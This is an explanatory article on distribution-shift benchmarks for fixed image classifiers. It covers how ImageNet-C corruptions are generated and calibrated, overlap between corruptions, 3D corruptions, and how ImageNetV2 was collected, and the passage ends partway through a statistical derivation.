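# Benchmarks that test a fixed classifier under specified distribution shifts

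## What these benchmarks test

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "Persian cat" or "school bus". Developers usually report how often the label is right on test pictures that resemble the training pictures. Researchers who run a distribution-shift benchmark also measure the unchanged classifier's accuracy on pictures that differ from the training pictures in a known way. For example, a program may have added noise or fog to the pictures, or they may come from a different camera, hospital or artistic style.

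A classifier can be much less accurate on shifted images than on the standard test set. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) lists an ordinary ResNet-50, a neural network long used as a reference model, at 76.52% accuracy on the standard test photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Its accuracy is 38.12% on copies of those photographs with blur, noise, simulated weather and similar damage. Accuracy can also fall on undamaged photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs from Flickr, the site that supplied the originals, and followed the original collection process as closely as they could. The accuracy of ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family, dropped from 78.3% on the original test photographs to 67.0% on the new ones.

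Newer models have narrowed these gaps without closing them. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter image model from Meta. A simple classifier on top of it scores 88.4% on the standard ImageNet photographs and 81.4% on the new ones that Recht and colleagues collected. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested six other large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, including JPEG compression and brightness changes. They found that the models' internal representations of an image were generally not robust to these edits, and that classifiers built on those representations became less accurate.

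### The common design

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, describe the design that nearly all of these benchmarks share. A researcher trains a model on a fixed training set, then evaluates it on a standard test set and on one with a distribution shift. "Distribution" here means the whole population of labelled images from which a dataset is a sample. Taori and colleagues call a shift synthetic if it was made by modifying existing images, and natural if the images are unmodified and come from a different source.

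The shift also needs a precise name, such as "the standard test images with motion blur at strength 3", so that other researchers know exactly what a score refers to. "Harder pictures" is too vague to reproduce or debate. Related shifts are grouped into families. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), for instance, covers three families: corrupted photographs, unaltered photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers, and renditions such as paintings.

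A classifier is "fixed" if it doesn't change during the test, however it was trained. Many current studies start from a large pre-trained model, freeze it, and fit only a final linear layer on clean images. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) trains the linear layer this way, then scores it on corrupted copies of the test images. This still counts as a test of a fixed model because no part of the model learns from the corrupted images.

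### Training, validation and test sets

Developers fit the model's parameters on a training set and use a separate validation set to choose between versions of the model, for example to decide how long to train. They use a third set, the test set, only for the final measurement.

A test set stands in for future data. Developers want to know a classifier's error rate over the whole distribution, but nobody has the whole distribution, so they estimate the rate from a sample. This estimate is quite precise. Recht and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy extends at most about one percentage point either way. Sampling error therefore does not explain a drop of eleven points. However, the estimate is only reliable for future data that come from the same distribution as the test set. Shift benchmarks test how a classifier performs when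 the data come from a different distribution.

Two datasets dominate this work. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. *U-JEPA* (2026) gives these figures for its own evaluation. Researchers normally use ImageNet's *validation* set as the test set. Recht and colleagues also used it this way, because most papers had developed and tested their models on it. "Clean accuracy" on ImageNet therefore almost always means accuracy on those 50,000 images.

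CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 32×32-pixel images and is much smaller than ImageNet, which has about 24 times as many training images and roughly 100 times as many pixels in each. CIFAR-10 is popular because experiments on it take little compute, but the results may not carry over to larger images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) found in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* that scores on corrupted 32×32-pixel images did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones.

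The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's most probable label is correct. Some papers also report top-5 accuracy, the share for which the correct label is among the model's five most probable. Top-5 accuracy is used because a photograph may show several objects while the dataset records only one.

### Covariate shift

Most of these benchmarks aim at one particular kind of change, covariate shift. "Covariates" is the statistician's word for the inputs. One can split the distribution of labelled images into two parts:

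$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

In this section, $x$ is an image and $y$ is its label. $P(x)$ describes which images appear and how often, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the rule that links an image to its correct label. Under covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, adding snow to a photograph of a school bus makes the image unusual, but its correct label is still "school bus".

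Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits tinted by a program, with a different relation between colour and label in different parts of the data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that this shift changes the true mapping from image to label, whereas the shifts in the other datasets they use probably change only the images. A classifier that learned the old mapping perfectly will still make mistakes if the mapping changes, so mistakes can be attributed entirely to the classifier only if the mapping has stayed the same.

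In practice the rule stays only approximately the same. A strong enough corruption can erase the object, making it impossible to recover the label from the image. With natural shifts, the people who labelled the new images may have made more mistakes or applied different standards. Taori and colleagues therefore limited their natural test sets to those that people had thoroughly reviewed. They also cite an experiment in which humans were about as accurate on the new ImageNet photographs as on the old ones. Without such checks, it is hard to tell how much of an accuracy drop a better classifier could have avoided.

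### Average case and worst case

The standard definition of corruption robustness comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, and $(x,y)$ is an image with its correct label, drawn from the ordinary distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that also supplied the training data. A corruption $c$ is a function that takes an image and returns an altered one, so $c(x)$ might be the same photograph in fog. The classifier labels the altered image correctly when $f(c(x)) = y$, and $\mathbb{P}$ is the probability of this over images drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, which is the accuracy under one corruption. $C$ is the set of corruptions, and $\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}$ averages this accuracy over the set, weighting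 each corruption by how often it occurs.

In the definition, the weights approximate how often each corruption occurs in the real world. No one knows those frequencies in general, so benchmarks typically give each corruption type equal weight. Suppose a classifier is right 60% of the time in fog and 20% of the time under motion blur. Its equal-weight average is 40%, but its accuracy would be close to 60% on images from a fixed camera at a foggy harbour, and might be far below 40% on images from a camera on a motorcycle. The average is good for comparing models under agreed conditions, but it doesn't predict a model's accuracy in any particular place.

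Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich give a common formulation:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

$\delta$ is a pattern of small changes that an attacker adds to the pixel values. $\|\delta\|_p$ is its size, and $p$ sets how size is measured; with $p = \infty$, the size is the largest change to any single value. The budget $b$ is a small number that caps the size, and "min" selects the change that does the most harm. As written, the formula applies one $\delta$ to every image. The usual measure is stricter because the attacker can choose a different $\delta$ for each image. Croce and colleagues define this measure, robust accuracy, as the fraction of images that the classifier gets right under every allowed change.

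On that measure, the ResNet-50 from the opening example scores 0.0% when each pixel value can change by up to 4 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Researchers can measure robustness to corruptions directly by running the model on the altered images and counting its correct answers. Worst-case accuracy generally takes too much computation to calculate exactly, so they estimate it by running the strongest attacks they have. The result is an upper bound, which a better attack may lower.

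Robustness to attacks and robustness to common corruptions don't reliably go together, so calling a model "robust" means little without specifying what it is robust to. On the ImageNet leaderboard that Croce and colleagues published, the best model against attacks was a wider ResNet trained to resist them. It scored 38.14% under attack, but its 34.60% on common corruptions was lower than the ordinary ResNet-50's score. Its clean accuracy was also about eight points lower, which probably explains part of the gap. On CIFAR-10, however, the adversarially trained models on the corruption leaderboard all beat the ordinary one.

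### Three neighbouring kinds of test

Other research uses some of the same images for different purposes, and its results are easy to confuse with results from these benchmarks. In *domain generalization*, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz define it, researchers train models on several labelled domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and compare learning algorithms by how well the models do on a held-out domain. In *test-time adaptation*, the subject of *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), a procedure uses the shifted images to change the model or its outputs during the test, so the score does not describe a fixed model. In *out-of-distribution detection*, the task is to flag, rather than label, inputs that belong to none of the classifier's classes, such as a picture of a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

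### Where the tests came from

Speech researchers were the first to build benchmarks of this kind. In their review of related work, Hendrycks and Dietterich mention several popular datasets of noisy test audio, including Hirsch and Pearce's Aurora framework (2000). Street noise and background chatter were constant, unsolved problems for speech recognition, and the field paid more attention to them than to sounds designed by an attacker.

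*Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) tested four image-recognition networks on 10,000 ImageNet images altered with blur, noise, reduced contrast and two kinds of compression at increasing strengths. Blur and noise lowered accuracy the most for all four networks. One network correctly labelled a Persian cat in the original image, but labelled it "toy poodle" after slight blur and "chow-chow" after slight noise. At a high noise level, average accuracy fell below 20%, although people could still recognise the images easily. Compression lowered accuracy only at very low quality settings.

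*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) found human vision more robust than the networks to noise, low contrast and a family of warping distortions. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reported similar results from a larger study, with twelve kinds of image degradation and nearly 83,000 human trials in a laboratory. Its most important finding for benchmark design was that networks trained directly on a distortion beat people on that exact distortion, but the skill did not transfer to others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) performed at chance level on uniform noise, even though the two look much alike to a person. A high score on a corruption that was in the training data is therefore weak evidence of how well a network will handle other corruptions.

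These early studies each chose their own distortions and strengths, so their results were hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich released the first version of ImageNet-C in July 2018 and the final one in 2019, with 15 types of corruption at five strengths each. They wanted a fixed suite partly to prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". They also asked researchers not to train on the test corruptions. Recht and colleagues released their new ImageNet photographs in 2019 too, so researchers could compare a natural shift with the synthetic ones.

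### Why safety researchers wanted them

Before these suites existed, "robustness" in machine learning often meant adversarial robustness. Dodge and Karam objected that a system in ordinary use is unlikely to encounter noise chosen to be worst-case, and much more likely to encounter flaws from the camera or from the transmission or storage of an image. Hendrycks and Dietterich presented ImageNet-C as a way to see which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite self-driving systems that perform poorly in unfamiliar light or weather, and medical models that fail outside the hospital that supplied their data.

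The concern is still current. In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's driving software after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's letter *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows that the agency had upgraded the case to an engineering analysis by July 2026. It is examining whether the software fails to detect reduced visibility and alert the driver in time. Corruption benchmarks imitate conditions like these, which are slow and dangerous to test on real roads. However, a driving system is far more than an image classifier, so no score on ImageNet-C would settle NHTSA's question.

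Benchmarks are practical because they take fewer resources than physical testing. However, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* that a fixed benchmark covers only some real-world conditions, and that physically testing the rest takes resources. The approach has spread beyond classifiers. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), also motivated by safety-critical use, uses 133 corruption settings to test 11 models that answer questions about images.

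### The steps of the work

Building or running a benchmark requires roughly the following steps. Readers judging a robustness claim can also use them to check the work behind it.

1. Choose the shifts, and make or collect the test images. Check that a person can still give the correct label.
2. Run the unchanged model on the clean and the shifted images, with the same set of classes for both, and compute the scores. Keep the results for each corruption and severity, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them.
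3. Correct for clean accuracy. A model that is better at everything will usually score higher on shifted images too, without being any less sensitive to the shift.
4. Compare the test corruptions with the augmentations, the altered images that developers add to the training data. If they overlap, the shift is not new to the model.
5. Ask the same question about the original training images. A model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the internet has probably had sketches, paintings and foggy photographs among them.
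6. If the claim is about real-world conditions and the evidence comes from synthetic corruptions, look for evidence that the one predicts the other.
7. Read the errors themselves. Two models with the same accuracy can fail on quite different images, and for a deployed system it matters a good deal whether a blurred pedestrian becomes a cyclist or a lamp post.

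## Generating corrupted test images

A synthetic-shift test set is cheap to make, because a program alters images that people have already labelled. ImageNet-C, the set that Hendrycks and Dietterich released, is the usual model for new ones. It has 15 types of corruption in four families:

- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
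- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption type has five severity levels, which makes 75 conditions. The program applies every condition to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, producing 3.75 million corrupted images that keep their original labels. Because every condition uses the same photographs, a difference in accuracy between two conditions must come from the corruption.

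Most of the 15 types imitate something that happens to real images. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and frost forms when ice crystals coat a lens or window. (ImageNet-P, a companion set, instead uses sequences of slightly changing images to test whether a model's prediction stays stable.)

### How the program alters an image

YAMLE, a machine-learning library, includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code. One corruption from each family is enough to show how the code works.

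For Gaussian noise, the program rescales the pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 and adds to each a separate random number from a normal distribution with mean zero. The standard deviation is 0.08 at severity 1 and 0.38 at severity 5, or about 20 and 97 steps on the original scale. The program then clips the results to the range 0–1.

Motion blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels along a short line, as if the camera had moved during the exposure. The line is 21 pixels long at severity 1 and 41 at severity 5, where the weights also spread further along it. The line's angle is random, up to 45 degrees either way.

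Fog takes more work. The program builds a random cloud pattern on a coarse grid, then fills in the midpoints again and again. Each new point is the average of its neighbours plus a random offset, and the offsets shrink as the grid gets finer. The program then combines the cloud with the photograph:

$$x' = (x + cF)\,\frac{m}{m + c}$$

Here $x$ is the image on the 0–1 scale, $m$ is its highest pixel value, $F$ is the cloud pattern (also between 0 and 1) and $c$ is the thickness of the fog. If $m$ is 1, the program multiplies the original image by $1/(1+c)$. The thickness rises from 1.5 at severity 1 to 3 at severity 5, so the image fades from 40% to 25% of its original strength. At high severities the random offsets also shrink more slowly, which makes the fog patchier.

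JPEG compression is the simplest of the four. The program saves the image as a JPEG file at a low quality setting and opens it again. The setting is 25 at severity 1 and 7 at severity 5.

### Smaller versions

CIFAR-10-C applies the same kinds of corruption to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. According to the data page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), each corruption file starts with the 10,000 images at severity 1 and ends with the 10,000 at severity 5. Anyone who shuffles a file loses track of each image's severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made versions for Tiny ImageNet and for ImageNet at 64×64 pixels.

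The settings for small images are much gentler, as YAMLE's code shows:

| Corruption | What the setting controls | ImageNet size, severity 1 → 5 | CIFAR-10 size, severity 1 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation of the noise | 0.08 → 0.38 | 0.04 → 0.10 |
| Motion blur | length of the line, in pixels | 21 → 41 | 13 → 19 |
| Fog | thickness $c$ | 1.5 → 3 | 0.2 → 1.5 |
| JPEG compression | quality (lower is worse) | 25 → 7 | 80 → 40 |
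| Contrast | share of the contrast that remains | 0.4 → 0.05 | 0.75 → 0.15 |

The most severe JPEG corruption for CIFAR-10 uses a higher quality setting than the mildest one for ImageNet. "Severity 5" therefore has no fixed meaning across datasets, and a claim about it is ambiguous without the dataset's name.

Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, adapted the idea to MNIST, a set of small black-and-white images of handwritten digits. They began with 31 corruptions and kept the 15 that lowered the accuracy of current models, left the digit readable, were plausible in the real world, and added something the others did not cover. They gave each corruption a single strength instead of five.

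Other researchers have built corrupted test sets for object detection, image segmentation, face recognition and traffic-sign recognition.

### Choosing the severities

The mildest level should reduce a good model's accuracy somewhat, and the harshest should leave the object recognizable to people. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their own range as "negligible to pulverizing".

Images at the same severity level can be far harder to classify under one corruption than under another. AlexNet, the 2012 network that ImageNet-C uses as a reference, mislabels 43.5% of clean images. Its average error over the five severity levels is 56.5% under the brightness corruption and 92.3% under impulse noise.

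A designer can put the levels on a common scale by measuring how far each corrupted image is from its original. One such measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. For pixel values between 0 and 1 it is

$$\text{PSNR} = -10 \log_{10}(\text{MSE})$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values. A lower PSNR means more damage. For Gaussian noise the MSE is simply the square of the standard deviation, if one ignores clipping. The five levels in ImageNet-C then come out at 21.9, 18.4, 14.9, 11.7 and 8.4 decibels, which is a nearly even ladder.

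Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured the severity levels of ImageNet-C-style corruptions with PSNR, SSIM (which compares local structure) and LPIPS (which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look). The levels were not evenly spaced, and for some corruptions the measured damage didn't rise steadily with severity. This can happen with "saturate", an extra ImageNet-C corruption whose code drains colour from an image at severities 1 and 2 but exaggerates it at severities 3 to 5. Becker and colleagues also found that the levels of "Gaussian blur" didn't match between two programs that both offer it at severities 1 to 5.

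Image measures describe how much an image has changed, but two equal changes may not be equally hard for a classifier. Designers can also calibrate severity against classifier accuracy. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that base each decision on named concepts. They set severities with PSNR and SSIM, and chose the top level so that accuracy fell clearly but stayed above chance. Staying above chance matters because accuracy can't distinguish models that are all guessing. However, the test then depends on which models the designer used to calibrate it, and severity levels that suit this year's models may be too easy for next year's.

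Above-chance accuracy on corrupted images doesn't prove that their labels are still valid, because a classifier may guess from the background or pick up traces that people can't see. Zhang and colleagues describe their severity-5 images as "visibly destroyed". At severity 5, the contrast corruption in ImageNet-C squeezes each colour channel into about 13 of the 256 available levels, which leaves the picture nearly a single flat colour.

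The most direct way to check that corrupted images are still recognizable is to show people a sample from every corruption at its highest severity, without the original beside it, and ask for the label. If they often fail, the designer should lower the severity or drop that level. Mu and Gilmer inspected their images by eye and found that people could easily read most of the digits their basic network misclassified.

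Levels that are too easy do less harm, but they pull the average toward the score on clean images. The basic network in *MNIST-C* was right on 99.22% of clean digits and 98.26% of digits with shot noise, so shot noise barely tests it. It was right on only 56.33% of digits shifted horizontally or vertically. That corruption and one other, which reduces a digit to its outline, account for more than half of the network's errors across all 15 corruptions.

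### Random variation and reproducible files

Real fog differs from one photograph to the next even when it is equally thick. ImageNet-C therefore varies each corruption within a severity level where possible. Each fog image gets its own cloud pattern, and the direction of motion blur changes between images. Without this variation, a model might score well by handling only one particular pattern.

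When a corruption uses random numbers, two people who run the same code get different test images. Designers can avoid this by publishing the finished images, as Hendrycks and Dietterich did, or by fixing the random numbers, as TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, does in its version of ImageNet-C. The published ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so they have slight compression damage in addition to the named corruption.

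Copies of the code can also differ from the original. YAMLE's developers rewrote motion blur to avoid depending on another software library. Their frost function lists settings for ImageNet-sized images but stops with an error when run with them. TensorFlow corrected the order of cropping and resizing, according to its release notes. A benchmark report should therefore state which files or version of the code produced the images.

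### Avoiding near-duplicates

In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) complain that designers usually pick corruptions arbitrarily. A set with many similar corruptions counts one weakness several times. To detect this, they propose a score for how much two corruptions overlap.

They train three copies of the same network. The model $m_0$ sees only clean images, $m_1$ also sees images with corruption 1, and $m_2$ also sees images with corruption 2. $R_1(m)$ is the accuracy of model $m$ under corruption 1 divided by its clean accuracy, and $R_2(m)$ is the same ratio for corruption 2. The overlap is

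$$O = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2(m_1)-R_2(m_0)}{R_2(m_2)-R_2(m_0)} + \frac{R_1(m_2)-R_1(m_0)}{R_1(m_1)-R_1(m_0)}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the *other* corruption with the benefit of training on the corruption itself. Suppose the clean model keeps 40% of its accuracy under corruption 2. Training on corruption 2 raises this to 80%, and training on corruption 1 raises it to 70%. The first fraction is then 30/40, or 0.75. A score of 0 means training on either corruption gives no protection against the other, and identical corruptions score 1.

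In ImageNet-C, the noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped significantly. The overlap was greatest among the three noises, four blurs and pixelation, which make up eight of the 15 types. Laugros and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained with ANT, which adds deliberately difficult noise to the training images. Its corruption error (its error as a percentage of AlexNet's) was 21 points lower than an ordinary ResNet-50's on those eight types, but only 5 points lower on the other seven. Because those eight types overlap so much, an average over all 15 makes the model's robustness look more general than it is.

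The names and appearances of two corruptions are a poor guide to whether training on one will help a network with the other. Geirhos and colleagues found that training on salt-and-pepper noise did not help with uniform noise, whereas training on one of the three noises in ImageNet-C does help with the others. The two studies used different noises and different training, so neither result shows what will happen with a new pair.

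Computing the overlaps for ImageNet-C meant training thirty models, which took two weeks on one graphics processor. Anyone who already has a varied collection of trained models can check for overlap with less computation by measuring each model's accuracy drop under every corruption and seeing which drops are correlated across models. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, did this for 21 models after using overlap scores to sort 40 corruptions into six categories. Five categories covered spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, and the sixth was a mixture. The average correlation between accuracy drops was 0.67 for corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for corruptions in different ones. A designer can use such categories to balance a test set, for example by taking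 two corruptions from each.

Overlap scores can also show what a test set leaves out. Laugros and colleagues found two simple corruptions that had no overlap with anything in ImageNet-C. One paints over the edge of the image, and the other covers a random square. They then tested both on four networks trained to be more robust. All four beat the ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, but three did worse than it on both new corruptions.

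### Holding some corruptions back

If developers use the 15 test corruptions to choose between versions of a model, they will gradually fit the model to the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore supply four extra corruptions for validation, one for each family:

- speckle noise, which is stronger where the image is brighter
- Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours and gives nearer ones more weight
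- spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens
- saturate, which makes colours weaker or stronger

Mu and Gilmer's network was much more accurate on corruptions it had been trained on. When they trained it on all 31 of their corruptions, its average accuracy on them was 98.0%. When they left out one corruption at a time and tested on it, the average was 91.7%, barely above the 90.4% of a network trained only on clean digits.

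Some papers depart from the original division. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) treats ImageNet-C as a single set of 19 corruptions, which leaves none for validation. *BIRD* (2025), a study of how to pass robust behaviour from one network to another, reverses the roles by training "teacher" networks on the 15 main types and using the four extra ones as the final test for "student" networks. This design is legitimate, but success on the extra types is weaker evidence of general robustness than it may seem. Speckle noise and Gaussian blur closely resemble corruptions the teachers had seen, and noises and blurs are the groups in which training on one member tends to help with the rest. Holding back a whole family, such as all the weather effects, would be a harder test of whether robustness carries over to new kinds of corruption.

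### Adding depth and geometry

Corruptions that take only a few lines of code can be unrealistic. The outline corruption in MNIST-C is a standard edge-detection filter, and it is hard to think of a camera fault that would have the same effect. Even the more realistic corruptions in ImageNet-C ignore depth. The fog is as likely to hide a dog in the foreground as the hills behind it, and the motion blur smears near and far objects equally.

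Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, tackled this with 20 corruptions, most of which use the shape of the scene. Their fog follows the standard optical model:

$$I(p) = R(p)\,t(p) + A\,\big(1 - t(p)\big), \qquad t(p) = e^{-\beta d(p)}$$

$R(p)$ is the clean image at pixel $p$, $I(p)$ is the foggy one, and $A$ is the light that the fog scatters towards the camera. The transmission $t(p)$ is the fraction of the object's light that gets through. It falls with the distance $d(p)$, at a rate that depends on the fog's density $\beta$. If 80% of the light from an object 10 metres away reaches the camera, about 33% arrives from an object 50 metres away.

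For motion blur, the program turns the image into a cloud of points in space, moves a virtual camera through it and averages the views. Nearby objects smear more than distant ones, as in a real photograph. For defocus blur, it splits the scene into layers by distance and keeps one sharp. Other corruptions add light sources, imitate video compression, turn the camera, or choose a viewpoint from which one object hides another. Kar and colleagues matched the severities to those of ImageNet-C by giving corresponding corruptions the same average SSIM.

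Ordinary photographs don't record distances, so for ImageNet the program estimates them with a neural network. Kar and colleagues tested this on scenes with known distances and found a correlation of 0.79 between a model's errors on images made with the true distances and its errors on images made with the estimates. They also compared their focus effects with ones made in Adobe After Effects, a professional graphics program, and found a correlation of 0.80. Flat defocus blur matched the After Effects images less well. Both checks used a model that predicts the orientation of surfaces, so they are only indirect evidence about classifiers. Some corruptions, including changes of viewpoint, need a full 3D model of the scene, which estimated distances can't supply.

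Classifiers that do well on the flat version mostly do well on the 3D version too. One exception is the ANT network, which had a lower error on ImageNet-C than a network trained with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image. The two networks had about the same error on the 3D version. This fits the earlier finding that most of ANT's advantage was on noise and blur.

### Combining several sets

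Recent studies often use more than one set of corruptions. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, combined ImageNet-C, the 3D version, ImageNet-C-bar (a set designed to be unlike ImageNet-C) and corrupted copies of the newer photographs that Recht and colleagues collected. They computed a mean corruption error for each set and averaged the four. *Later Is Better* (2026) covers ten corruptions from ImageNet-C-bar and twelve from the 3D version, but only at severity 5 and on 5,000 images. Zhang and colleagues took four corruptions from ImageNet-C and added six that imitate sensor faults, such as missing pixels. Becker and colleagues assembled 59 corruptions for object detection: 19 in the style of ImageNet-C, 24 from research on image quality, and 16 that imitate camera or system failures. They label each corruption by where in the imaging process it arises and by what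 it looks like, to make gaps and clusters easier to spot.

Using more sets adds variety but doesn't eliminate double counting. Noise appears in ImageNet-C, in ImageNet-C-bar and among the 3D corruptions, so an average over all of them still weights noise heavily. An average of set averages also gives each corruption in a small set more influence than one in a large set, and it can improve even when results on one set get worse. When Yang and colleagues applied their method to a network trained with AugMix, the four-set average improved from 74.4 to 71.9 (lower is better), while the error on ImageNet-C-bar rose slightly, from 74.8 to 75.4.

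## Collecting naturally shifted test images

Natural shifts take more work than synthetic ones because someone has to find new images and confirm what they show. The rule for which images to keep can also change how hard the test is. Researchers have used five main methods to obtain natural shifts, and each has a typical fault.

### Repeating the original collection

Recht and colleagues wanted to know whether a decade of work on the same test images had made ImageNet accuracies misleading. They built their new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original process as follows:

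1. They searched Flickr for the names of each class, starting with photographs from the year after ImageNet's final release in July 2012. The ImageNet team might already have used up the good images from earlier years. They sorted the results by upload date, because Flickr's "relevance" ranking may rely on a model trained on ImageNet. The searches produced 208,145 candidates.
2. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, saw grids of 48 images and picked those that showed the class. At least ten workers saw each image. The share of workers who picked an image is its *selection frequency*. Each grid included some original ImageNet images, so the same workers rated old and new images together.
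3. The team removed near-duplicates, both among the new images and between the new images and ImageNet.
4. For each class, they sorted the original images into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish images had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones would too.
5. They checked every image by hand and replaced the faulty ones, which took 33 rounds. They ran no models on the images until they had finished.

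The resulting set has 10,000 images. Every model did worse on it, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of the models barely changed. A similar test set for CIFAR-10 has 2,000 new images, and accuracy on it was 3 to 15 points lower.

To explain the drops, Recht and colleagues split them into three parts. Let $S$ be the original test set and $S'$ the new one, let $D$ and $D'$ be the distributions they come from, and let $L$ be a model's error rate. The rise in error is then

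$$L_{S'} - L_S = \underbrace{(L_D - L_S)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_D)}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{S'} - L_{D'})}_{\text{generalization gap}}$$

The adaptivity gap comes from reusing a test set. Developers who keep checking their models against $S$ may end up with models that suit those particular images, and whose error on $S$ is therefore lower than their true error on $D$. The distribution gap arises if the new images differ systematically from the old ones. The generalization gap is the sampling error in $S'$, which is too small to explain the drops.

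Nobody can measure $L_D$ directly, so a single model's results can't show whether its accuracy fell because of adaptivity or a change in distribution. Recht and colleagues therefore compared many models. Newer models come after more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so if adaptivity were the main cause, they should have lost the most accuracy. Instead, they lost slightly less than older ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test images came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The team concluded that the distribution gap was the most likely cause, but conceded that their method would miss a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

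A distribution gap can be very hard to detect. Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell the new CIFAR-10 images from the old ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Adding half of the new images to a network's training data raised its accuracy on the other half only slightly, from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another.

### How annotators change the difficulty

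Recht and colleagues drew three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates, using a different rule for each:

| Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

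The team had checked the labels in all three sets by hand, but average accuracy still differed by about 14 points between the easiest and hardest sets. This gap is roughly as large as the full range of accuracies among the convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and a few models designed to match it. Describing a test set only as "new images collected like ImageNet" therefore omits collection details that can affect accuracy as much as the choice of model.

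The first row of the table is puzzling because the matched set should have been about as easy as the original, whose images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 with the same workers. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue that the two sets only appeared to match.

They illustrate the problem using two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few of the fair ones may land heads every time. Those coins have the same results as the rigged ones, but they are unlikely to land heads on all of the next ten flips.

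Ten workers likewise give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency. Many Flickr candidates are poor examples of their class, whereas the ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter. If a candidate has a measured frequency of 0.75, its true frequency is probably lower and it got lucky with its ten workers. An ImageNet image with the same measurement probably has a higher true frequency. In symbols, if $s$ is the true frequency and $\hat{s}$ the measured one,

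$$p(s \mid \hat{s}) \propto p(s)\,p(\hat{s} \mid s)$$

The measurement error $p(\hat{s} \mid s)$ is the same for both groups of images, but the starting distribution $p(s)$ is not.

Engstrom and colleagues also work through a simplified case in which the true frequencies follow beta distributions, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The Flickr candidates have parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the ImageNet images have $\alpha + 1$ and $\beta$. If $n$ workers rate each image, the true frequencies in the "matched" set follow a mixture:

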